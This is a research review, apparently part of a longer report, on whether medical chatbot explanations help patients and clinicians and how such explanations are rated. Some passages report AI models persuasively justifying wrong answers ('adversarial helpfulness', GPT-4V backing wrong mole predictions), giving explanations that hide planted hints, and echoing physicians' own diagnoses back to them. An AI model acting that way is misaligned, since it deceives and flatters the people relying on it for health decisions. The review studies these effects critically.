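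The public may care less about explanations in medicine than researchers assume. In 2021, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between more accurate AI systems and ones that could explain themselves better. They favoured accuracy for healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. Chatbot users don't face this choice, because the chatbot gives an explanation with its answer. But the juries' choices suggest that a patient who rates an explanation highly would not necessarily accept a less accurate system to get it.

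### Do patients prefer "what if" explanations?

The Bioengineer.org article *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) rated explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal explanations, which name what brought something about, and mechanistic ones, which describe how it happened. The patient proxies reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations.

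In the calf example, a causal explanation would name the long flight. A mechanistic one would add that blood moves slowly through the veins of a leg that stays still, and slow-moving blood can clot. A counterfactual one would be "If both legs had swollen equally, I would have been less worried about a clot." Patients might like the counterfactual form because they can check it by looking at their legs, whereas a doctor already knows why swelling in one leg is more worrying than swelling in both. This is a guess, and the reported result doesn't test it.

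Earlier research gives reasons to be careful with the finding. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, counterfactuals gave users a richer picture of how a system made decisions, but users didn't always prefer them to simpler explanations. In another, counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but didn't significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler approaches. The 750 people who watched Woodcock and colleagues' symptom checker showed no preference for the counterfactual version. People's preference for counterfactuals may depend on the scenario and may have little to do with how much they learn from them.

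### Knowledge, needs or questionnaires

The gap between clinicians' and lay readers' judgments may exist because clinicians know things that patients don't, because the two groups want different things from a text, or because researchers asked them different questions.

Much of the difference between clinicians' and patients' ratings comes from the questionnaires. Afolabi and colleagues' groups shared no criterion, and the pooled radiology studies put most of their questions to only one group. A physician's 3.49 for accuracy and a lay person's 4.20 for ease don't show whether the two disagree, since one person could give both scores to the same reply. Han's study is the exception, as parents and cardiologists both rated helpfulness and still differed, but one group was judging and the other was predicting.

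Clinicians and lay readers do differ in knowledge. A reader who has never heard that a clot can travel to the lungs can't notice that the calf reply leaves this out. The physicians' ratings of the models differed most on completeness, by 1.21 points, and lay readers are worst placed to judge that quality. In a skin diagnosis experiment described by Columbia DBMI, a chatbot's explanations were much less persuasive to people with more clinical training, though they still had some effect. But lay readers can recognize quality to some extent. Their trust in Gemini's replies rose with the physicians' ratings for accuracy (a correlation of 0.47), although the correlations for ChatGPT and Claude were only 0.03 and 0.12. Gemini had the lowest accuracy, so perhaps its worst replies were bad enough for lay readers to notice.

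The evidence for different needs comes mostly from interviews, which record what people say they want, not how they rate a text. Clinicians may be held responsible for what a patient does after reading, a concern patients don't have. That would explain why clinicians' ratings dropped when they were asked about release or harm, but not why parents and cardiologists disagreed about how helpful a summary would be to a family, unless the cardiologists inadvertently judged whether they would be comfortable sending it.

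On this evidence, most of the reported disagreement between clinicians and patients arises because they answer different questions. Differences in knowledge probably explain much of the rest, especially where texts contain errors. It is plausible that different needs also contribute, but this is largely untested.

### Whose rating should count?

Researchers usually let clinicians decide whether a chatbot's explanation is good. The case for this is that patients can't tell a true reason from a false one that sounds as good, and an error about a clot can kill. Han and colleagues object that evaluation still centres on clinicians and so may underestimate the value of these texts to families. If a doctor expects a summary to be of little use to parents but the parents find it very useful, the parents seem to be better judges of its usefulness to them.

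Patients and parents can judge better than clinicians whether an explanation made sense to them and addressed their worries. They are less able to judge whether it was true, and they assume it was when they rate its helpfulness. A parent who learned that a summary had left out a new infection would presumably want to change the rating. Clinicians have a similar problem when they rate clarity. They know what "oedema" means and can't easily imagine not knowing, so they have to predict what other people will understand.

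Averaging physicians' and lay people's marks would combine the weaknesses of both. In the invented marks below, for three replies about the calf, physicians rate safety and lay people rate ease of understanding.

| Reply | Physicians | Lay people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a week, because legs often swell on flights and recover. | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Unilateral oedema following prolonged immobility warrants assessment today. | 5 | 1 | 3 |
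| See a doctor today, because the calf swelled after a flight. | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

Averaging clinicians' and patients' scores can give a dangerous reply the same score as an unreadable one. It makes more sense to let clinicians reject texts that are wrong or unsafe and then let patients choose among the rest. The Stanford radiology rubric similarly blocks any report with a failing grade.

That arrangement gives clinicians a veto. If they reject every reply that a specialist would call incomplete, the remaining replies will tend to be long, and the ChatGPT correlations suggest that lay readers may find them less clear. Clinicians should therefore reject only replies that contain errors or omit something that would change what the reader ought to do, such as the warning about breathlessness. They shouldn't reject a reply for omitting a list of rarer causes of swelling.

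A hospital can run such a check before sending out a report, although Alabed and colleagues note that the extra work might make it impractical in most radiology departments. With a consumer chatbot, no clinician reviews each reply before the user reads it. The developer can only have clinicians rate a sample in advance, so catching errors depends more on the patient.

When clinicians and patients disagree strongly about an explanation, someone should read it to find out why, whichever group has the final say. If parents rate a summary highly and cardiologists rate it poorly, either it contains an error the parents didn't notice or it offers something families value that the cardiologists overlooked. Averaging the two groups' ratings would hide the disagreement.

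Ratings from physicians and lay people can't show whether an explanation gives the model's real reasons, although Afolabi and colleagues describe their physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness. Physicians rated ChatGPT highest for logic and accuracy, and lay raters rated it highest for trust, but it never acknowledged the hints planted in the same paper's exam questions.

### A study that could tell the readings apart

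A better experiment would ask clinicians and patients the same questions about the same replies. The researchers would write two versions of each reply, one sound and one with a serious omission. For example, the sound calf reply would tell the user to call an ambulance if they became breathless, and the flawed one would not. Half of the patients would also receive a short note from a specialist saying what a good reply must contain. Each possible cause of the gap would produce a different pattern of results.

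| If the gap comes from | With the same questions | On sound replies | When patients get the specialist's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questionnaires | It disappears | No gap | No gap |
| Different knowledge | It remains | Little or no gap | It shrinks |
| Different needs | It remains | It remains | Little change |

The clinicians would answer each question twice, once as a doctor who might use the reply and once as they think a patient would. If their predictions match the patients' ratings but their own ratings don't, they understand what patients want but want something else themselves. If their predictions are wrong, the cardiologists' low opinion of the summaries for families looks more like a misjudgement. The raters shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the replies, because the parents in Han's study were more favourable to language models before they read anything.

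Such a study would need more texts than existing studies have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as large as the one between ChatGPT's completeness and its difficulty, researchers would need about 55 replies from each model instead of 30. To test 45 correlations and correct for multiple comparisons, they would need about 115 from each. The patients should include people who left school early and people who have had the symptom being explained, since a panel of students in their twenties may find almost any reply easy to read.

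## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

High ratings from clinicians or patients don't show what readers will do when the advice is wrong. Users over-rely on a chatbot when they follow wrong advice, such as "Wait a week, because legs often swell on flights and recover", and under-rely on it when they ignore right advice, such as "See a doctor today". Few experiments give people both right and wrong advice, show the reasons to only some of them, and count both kinds of mistake. The largest such experiment in medicine is about moles.

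### Moles, with and without reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. (This is the Columbia and MIT study mentioned earlier, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.) Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Everyone saw the system's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation.

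| Support | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each addition to the bare prediction made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and written explanations had the largest effect. None of the additions helped people spot a wrong prediction. The overall differences between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant, but written explanations did a statistically significant amount of extra harm when the AI was wrong: 4.8 points after adjustment for differences between participants (95% interval 0.3 to 9.3).

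An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can read images, explained them. The researchers gave GPT-4V each prediction, right or wrong, and asked it only for an explanation. It couldn't see the classifier's reasons and had no chance to disagree, so its explanations were designed to justify whatever the classifier had predicted. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." A tutorial had just taught participants to look for asymmetry, so this probably seemed like a good reason.

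A chatbot that explains its own answer may also be justifying it after the fact, but it can express doubt or change the answer as it writes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. The 21-point loss may therefore be larger than a more cautious chatbot would cause.

### How often the AI has to be right

Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations gained lay people an extra 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost them an extra 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If those effects stay constant, and *p* is the share of predictions that are right, the two balance when

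4.8 × p = 6.5 × (1 − p), so p = 6.5 / 11.3 = 0.58

Explanations therefore work better than the prediction alone only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment it was right 83% of the time, so explanations worked better overall.

The 58% figure compares explained predictions with bare ones, but people might do better with no AI at all. By the same method, the AI has to be right about 61% of the time before explained predictions beat having no AI, and about 63% of the time before bare predictions do. If the AI were right 60% of the time, people would do better with explained predictions than with bare ones, but better still without the AI.

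The estimate is also rough. The break-even would be 6% if the extra loss were 0.3 points and 66% if it were 9.3 points, which are the ends of the adjusted interval. The effects probably wouldn't stay constant, since people who noticed a system was often wrong would presumably trust it less.

More importantly, the calculation counts every mistake equally. At the experiment's 83% accuracy, written explanations would be worse overall than the bare prediction if a mistake caused by wrong advice did more than 3.7 times as much harm as a success due to right advice did good. That is easy to imagine with cancer, because catching a melanoma is worth much more than sparing someone a needless appointment. Most of the improvement from AI support came from harmless moles that people would otherwise have taken for melanoma, and the figures imply that accuracy on actual melanomas rose by only about one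 percentage point.

### Physicians on a harder task

The 153 primary care physicians in the study had to type in their diagnoses, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the written explanation least (17.7), although this difference could easily be due to chance.

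Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects against misleading explanations. That is plausible, but the difficulty of the task could produce the same result. A physician who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the AI's wrong diagnosis. The lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so theirs could fall much further.

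To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, the researchers gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, including when it was wrong. The share of "deferential" participants, those who were right only on cases the AI got right, was 6.7 percentage points higher among students after adjustment. But this label also fits someone who ignored the AI and couldn't solve the cases it got wrong, so part of the gap may reflect the physicians' greater skill.

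Written explanations did improve how well physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit remained when the prediction was wrong. A doctor who is unsure when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient or order a biopsy. Among lay people, wrong predictions with written explanations had the opposite effect, making their confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

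### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result for explanations in medicine. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short history and one or two scans. One group worked alone. The others had advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short argument for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

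Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, but this gain includes the benefit of seeing a diagnosis. A fairer comparison is with radiologists who saw a diagnosis and little else. Those who saw step-by-step reasons were 7.2 points more accurate than that group (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

Even that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised the accuracy of its diagnoses, from 75% in the plain format to 80%. If every radiologist had copied the advice, this alone would have produced 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step format still did better. They found no significant effect when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong,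 but this also removed the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

After another adjustment, for the time radiologists took and the length of the advice and of their answers, the advantage over working alone shrank to 4.6 points and the advantage over the plain format to 2.5. This may or may not count against explanations. If step-by-step reasons work by making radiologists spend longer on a case, adjusting for time removes part of the real effect. But if any long text would have slowed them down as much, less of the benefit came from the reasons themselves.

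Spitzer and colleagues write that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list of five diagnoses. When the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time with step-by-step reasons, and 25% or 31% of the time with the plain format, depending on whether its brief explanation was sound. With the list, they adopted a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. Compared with the plain format, step-by-step reasons seem mainly to have made doctors more willing to accept right advice. This is still useful, since GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

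### Clinicians can be misled too

Medical training does not always protect people from wrong advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026), a physician's review of recent trials, describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 American clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points from their unaided level, and showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to recover the loss. The study tested visual explanations from an image model, so it doesn't directly concern a chatbot's written reasons, but it does show that knowing which parts of an image a model used may not be enough to tell that the model is wrong.

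*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of written advice that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six suggestions. One case described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and the antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease. The planted advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that appeared nowhere in the case.

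Physicians with the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, the gap is about 23 points on each. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did so, which suggests a larger effect on those who consulted it.

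Neither trial compared written explanations with bare answers, so neither can show whether the explanations caused the harm. But the Qazi trial is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the firewall. Its physicians had more information than a photograph provides, and an invented test result should have been fairly easy to notice.

### Convincing cases for wrong answers

Language models can argue for almost any answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) studied models that had to explain the answer they were given to a problem, much as GPT-4V did with the moles. They found that these explanations can make a wrong answer look right to both people and language models acting as judges, an effect they call "adversarial helpfulness". Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fan, Zhang and Yuan with a similar result.

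The effect appears even where people need no expert knowledge. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how plausible the answers to 100 everyday questions were, from 1 to 5. Each question had a right answer and a wrong one, and some raters first read an argument by GPT-4o. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer is the bedroom, but GPT-4o argued against it on the grounds that many households share bedrooms.

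A supporting argument raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point on average, but lowered the ratings of right answers by between a quarter and nearly half a point. Palta and colleagues suggest that people take an argument for something obvious as a sign that it may not be so obvious. On questions about social situations, the right answer's lead over the wrong one fell from 1.76 points to 1.03 when each came with a supporting argument. The arguments therefore made the two harder to tell apart, although the raters already had all the knowledge they needed.

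*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a pattern in people's decisions similar to the one in their plausibility ratings. People relied on the AI's predictions more when they read explanations, but they were no more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy no better. Those who saw only the prediction judged it fairly well, following right predictions more often than wrong ones. People also took longer with persuasive explanations, and fewer of those who read them outperformed the AI.

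### Reasons that readers can check

However, explanations can help people reject wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanation answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. They agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% without explanations. The published figures imply that the model was right on 60% of questions, and that people corrected about 47% of its errors with explanations and 27.5% without them.

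The results probably differ from those of the mole experiment because everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page. A reader who doubts a step in the argument can check it against the passage. Someone looking at a mole can see that it is asymmetrical, but not whether this degree of asymmetry matters. Health advice is usually more like the mole example. The user with the swollen calf can confirm that the leg swelled after a flight, but can't confirm from the chatbot's reply that such swelling usually goes away.

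Explanations by human experts led to much lower accuracy on the same questions, at 55.5%. So the language model's better result can't be due simply to people having reasons to read. People found the model's explanations clearer than the experts', which may have made them easier both to check and to believe.

### Asking a chatbot about one's symptoms

In these experiments, people judged advice that someone else had requested. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came closer to ordinary use. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what the patient might have and what level of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Most participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

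When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these people on the level of care and significantly better at naming a condition.

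The conversations went wrong at two points. Users often left out information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or a little more, but many users then didn't include it in their answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, so their choices were hardly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

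Over-reliance alone can't account for this, since users also didn't follow some good advice. The advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. But in some conversations, users steered a chatbot away from a mistake. The study had no group that saw answers without reasons, so it can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

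Sayres and Liu (2026), in *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions*, describe a more favourable result from Google, published in *JAMA Dermatology*. Researchers asked 2,345 lay people to imagine that the skin problems in photographs were their own. Some used a Google image model that offered three to seven possible conditions, each with textbook pictures and information, while others used ordinary searches. In the first group, 23% named the condition correctly, compared with 8% in the second. Part of the gain came from people being more willing to guess with the tool, but among those who named any condition, about 37% were right with the tool and 20% without it.

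This tool gave people material to compare with the photograph, rather than an argument for a diagnosis. Laypeople can make that comparison to some extent, but when the researchers secretly replaced the model's suggestions with those of a panel of dermatologists, still only 36% of participants named the condition. Knowing the name is of limited use to someone who then waits too long for treatment, and the tool didn't significantly help people choose what to do next. Those who used it were slightly more likely than the control group to choose something less urgent than a dermatologist would (30% compared with 27%).

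### What the age of the models changes

All the language models in these medical experiments date from 2023 or 2024. Current chatbots would give fewer wrong answers, which makes explanations look better on average. If a system were right 95% of the time and the effects measured on moles still held, adding written explanations to its predictions would gain about 46 correct decisions in every 1,000 and lose about 3, compared with showing the predictions alone.

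A lower error rate doesn't help the people who still receive wrong answers. Newer models write at least as fluently as older ones, and their mistakes probably fall on harder cases, where readers are less able to spot them. People who have rarely seen a chatbot fail may also check it less. None of these experiments tested that, so the 21-point loss could be too high or too low for a current system.

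The age of the model matters least in the Qazi trial, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. It matters most in the study by Bean and colleagues, where a better chatbot might ask about the symptoms that users leave out. That would fix the first problem in those conversations but not the second, which is what users do with a correct suggestion. In the radiologist study, a newer model might be equally accurate with and without step-by-step reasoning. That would remove the most serious confound and make it easier to see what effect the reasons have.

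### Deciding before seeing the AI's view

Many researchers recommend that people form their own opinion before they see the AI's, and MIT IMES reports this as a lesson of the mole study. Half the participants in that study worked in this order, and their final accuracy was no different from that of people who saw the AI's view first. The share of participants who were right only where the AI was right was higher among those who saw the AI's view first. The difference averaged 8.4 points among lay people, which was not significant, and was 19 points among physicians who read written explanations. But each combination of order and explanation had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points is a difference of roughly four people.

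Other trials also found no clear benefit from having doctors give their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Bihorac describes one in which 70 American physicians scored 85% for reasoning when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became gradually less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy but late ones hardly helped, because doctors had already made up their minds.

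In the trial with 70 physicians, when the AI had seen a physician's three diagnoses, its own answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined. When it answered first, that happened in only 3%. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as a second opinion may therefore be getting their own opinion back, just as the user with the swollen calf may be getting the cousin's. It seems sensible to write down one's own view first but not show it to the chatbot.

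Lay people may know too little to write down a useful view of their own. Someone who has never heard of a clot in the leg can commit to "probably a strain," but that guess doesn't help them test the chatbot's reasons.

### Arguments on both sides

A chatbot could also give the reasons against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tried this with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but usually couldn't solve the problems. They earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, supplied the answers, half of which were wrong, and another DeepSeek model wrote the arguments.

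| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that the other explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But their figures support a more favorable view of the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments.

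With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, each figure in the last column is based on about 100 judgements, so a drop of 7 points could easily be chance. Palta and colleagues' results are also evidence against the remedy. When their raters saw arguments both for and against an answer to an everyday question, the right answer's lead still shrank, from 1.76 points to 0.97 on social questions and from 1.94 to 1.46 on general ones. Two-sided arguments may help people who don't know the answer but confuse those who do.

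For health advice, most lay readers are in the first group. A two-sided reply about the calf could say that flights often cause leg swelling that goes away, but usually in both legs, and this user has it in only one. The second half gives the user something to check and a reason not to wait. A bare list of alternatives seems less useful, since the radiologists shown five diagnoses from GPT-4 often accepted the first.

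### Sources, warnings and confidence

In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies in the explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. Readers who open a source can check the answer against something other than the chatbot's own account. Bo and colleagues found that several measures against over-reliance led people to follow less wrong advice but did not make them better at choosing which advice to follow. This can happen when people become suspicious of all advice and reject good advice along with the bad.

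Training is popular with hospitals and employers, but there is little evidence that it works. Every physician in the Qazi trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, but it does show that they were still quite susceptible to wrong advice afterward.

Xu and colleagues suggest showing lay people similar photographs instead of written explanations, because comparing pictures takes more thought than accepting a story. In their data, however, the photographs also made wrong predictions more harmful, by 2.4 points compared with showing the prediction alone. Xu told Columbia DBMI that he would also like health chatbots to sometimes tell users, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." Such a warning helps only if it appears mainly on wrong answers. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's probabilities corrected more of its errors than those who saw only its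 answers (35% compared with 27.5%), but they also agreed with fewer of its right answers (55% compared with 62.5%), and their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

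## Whether the scores measure understanding

Most evaluators take a high rating as a sign that people will understand an explanation. This is justified only if ratings rise and fall with understanding and a different set of raters would give similar ratings. If a language model does the rating, its scores must also match people's.

### Feeling that one understands

Some studies report a "comprehension" score without testing whether readers understood the text. In *Patient-centered radiology reports with generative artificial intelligence*, a 2024 study of ChatGPT, two people without medical training rated how well they could follow radiology reports. The average rose from 2.71 for the originals to 4.69 for ChatGPT's simplified versions. The simplified reports clearly felt easier, but a reader who mistook a harmless cyst for a tumour could have given the same high rating.

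A randomised trial in Croatia measured both readers' comprehension and their impressions. Researchers at the University Hospital of Split gave 133 patients with non-metastatic breast cancer plain-language summaries of two medical reviews, one about exercise during treatment and one about psychological support. Sixty-seven patients read the original summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and 66 read versions by ChatGPT-4o. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *effectiveness of original vs ai generated plain language summaries of systematic reviews*, the researchers made the comparison because earlier studies had found that plain-language summaries often fail their lay readers.

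The results, published in October 2026, showed no significant overall difference in comprehension, clarity, trust, confidence in deciding or intention to follow the advice. A further analysis supported the equivalence of the two versions on everything except confidence. Patients who read ChatGPT's summary about psychological support felt significantly surer of their decision than those who read Cochrane's, with no matching gain in comprehension. With five outcomes and two topics, one such result could easily be chance. If the effect is real, a text that makes readers surer without teaching them more would score higher on an item about confidence.

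This trial gives a reason to doubt large advantages that rest on impressions alone, though it doesn't show that impressions mislead, because clarity and comprehension differed in the same direction. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (2025), 13 assessors, 11 of them laypeople, compared summaries by the same model and by human writers without knowing who wrote which. They gave ChatGPT's summaries a median readability score two points higher. The studies used different reviews and readers, and the assessors were not patients facing a decision. Still, a developer who had seen only the ratings would probably have expected patients to understand ChatGPT's summaries better.

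### A test that nearly everyone passes

Comprehension questions can show differences in understanding only if some readers get them wrong. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* (Lamb, 2026) evaluated Patiently AI, an app that uses GPT-4o to rewrite doctors' notes in plain language. Fifty-four adults read five invented notes next to the app's versions and each answered 11 questions, such as which medicine the doctor had added. They got 583 of 594 answers right, or 98.1%. They preferred the app's version in 70% of comparisons and the original in 21%.

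Participants saw both versions before answering a single set of questions, so the 98.1% doesn't show how well they understood either version alone. For example, a reader could have found the new medicine's name in the original note. Nobody answered the questions after reading only the original, so the study can't show that understanding improved, although Lamb writes that better understanding went with more confidence in care.

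The score would be of little use for ranking explanations even with a proper comparison group. Eleven wrong answers among 54 people mean that at least 43 of them got everything right, and the test can't tell those 43 apart. Any better explanation could gain at most 1.9 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, an evaluator needs roughly this many answers about each:

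n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers. If 98% of answers are right with one version and 99% with the other, n is about 2,300. If harder questions lower the shares to 60% and 70%, about 350 answers are enough.

Preferences varied much more than comprehension. On a scale where 5 is a strong preference for the app's version, the averages for the five notes ran from 3.41 to 4.30, while the share of correct answers never fell below 94%. The two least popular versions were written for a child and a teenager, and Lamb suggests that the adult participants found the tone unsuitable. They understood these versions well enough to pass, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the lower ratings.

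A harder test would be to ask readers new questions, as the philosopher Michael Scriven advised. For example, few readers could tell from the calf reply whether to keep the appointment if the swelling went down overnight, because the reply never mentions a clot.

### How far clinicians agree

Expert ratings are no more reliable if the experts disagree. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that predicts, for example, whether an intensive-care patient will die. A language model turned two rival analyses of the software's predictions into short texts. Four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, compared 50 pairs of these texts and chose the better text in each pair or called a tie.

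| Which text is better at ... | Fleiss' kappa | Majority votes: new analysis, older analysis, tie |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-level reasoning (finding clinical patterns instead of listing abnormal values) | 0.04 | 39, 4, 7 |
| Actionability | 0.18 | 23, 9, 18 |
| Faithfulness to the analysis behind it | −0.06 | 4, 4, 42 |

Agreement was close to chance on all three questions, partly because the specialists used ties so differently. On faithfulness, one called a tie on 45 of the 50 pairs and another never did. Yeo and colleagues point out that when two specialists both chose a winner for concept-level reasoning, they chose the same one 68% of the time. But this is only slightly above the rate expected from their general preferences alone. All four favoured the new analysis on most pairs, which would make them agree about 64% of the time, by a calculation from their published votes.

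The specialists thus agreed that one method was better overall, but hardly agreed on which individual texts were better. That level of agreement may be enough to choose between two methods, but not to rely on a single explanation's score, because another specialist might well have scored it differently.

Physicians agreed much more in *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six of them judged 300 answers by doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to real patients' questions. They rated answers both as a whole and sentence by sentence, and their agreement depended on what they were rating.

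| Agreement on | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Correctness suits sentence-by-sentence rating because a physician can check one claim without the rest of the answer, but relevance depends on how the sentences fit together. Risk is hard to rate either way because the rater has to notice a missing warning, such as the one about breathlessness that the calf reply left out. Even the 0.43 is uncertain, since it drops to 0.27 when the researchers combine the sentence ratings differently. Rating every sampled sentence took nearly eight minutes per answer instead of four, but rating three sentences gave much the same results as rating six.

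These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the four specialists because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters guessing at random would pick each option equally often. The two doctors in the earlier example, who agreed on 90 of 100 explanations, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, but their Randolph's kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Recalculated as Randolph's kappa, the specialists' agreement is about 0.29 for concept-level reasoning, 0.21 for actionability and 0.05 for faithfulness. The choice of statistic therefore explains some of the gap. The task probably explains much of the rest, since choosing between two competent texts is harder than spotting a false claim.

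### Agreeing that everything is good

Uniformly high marks can lower the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) even when raters hardly differ, as they probably did for the radiology summaries. A rough formula gives the size of the effect:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between raters of the same text)

Suppose raters' marks for the same text typically scatter by 0.7 points, a variance of 0.49. If the texts are all good and their true quality differs by only about 0.2 points, a variance of 0.04, the ICC is 0.04 / 0.53 = 0.08. Adding some bad texts, so that quality differs by a full point, raises the ICC to 1 / 1.49 = 0.67, even though the raters are no more careful than before.

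In Lamb's study, 15 reviewers, mostly health professionals and medical writers, rated the same ten outputs of the app. Every criterion averaged between 4.37 and 4.53 out of 5, and about 90% of marks fell within a point of the median for that text, but the intraclass correlations were low. Lamb attributes this to the lack of variation in the marks and prefers Gwet's coefficients, which don't drop sharply when nearly everyone gives the same mark. These ranged from 0.62 to 0.72.

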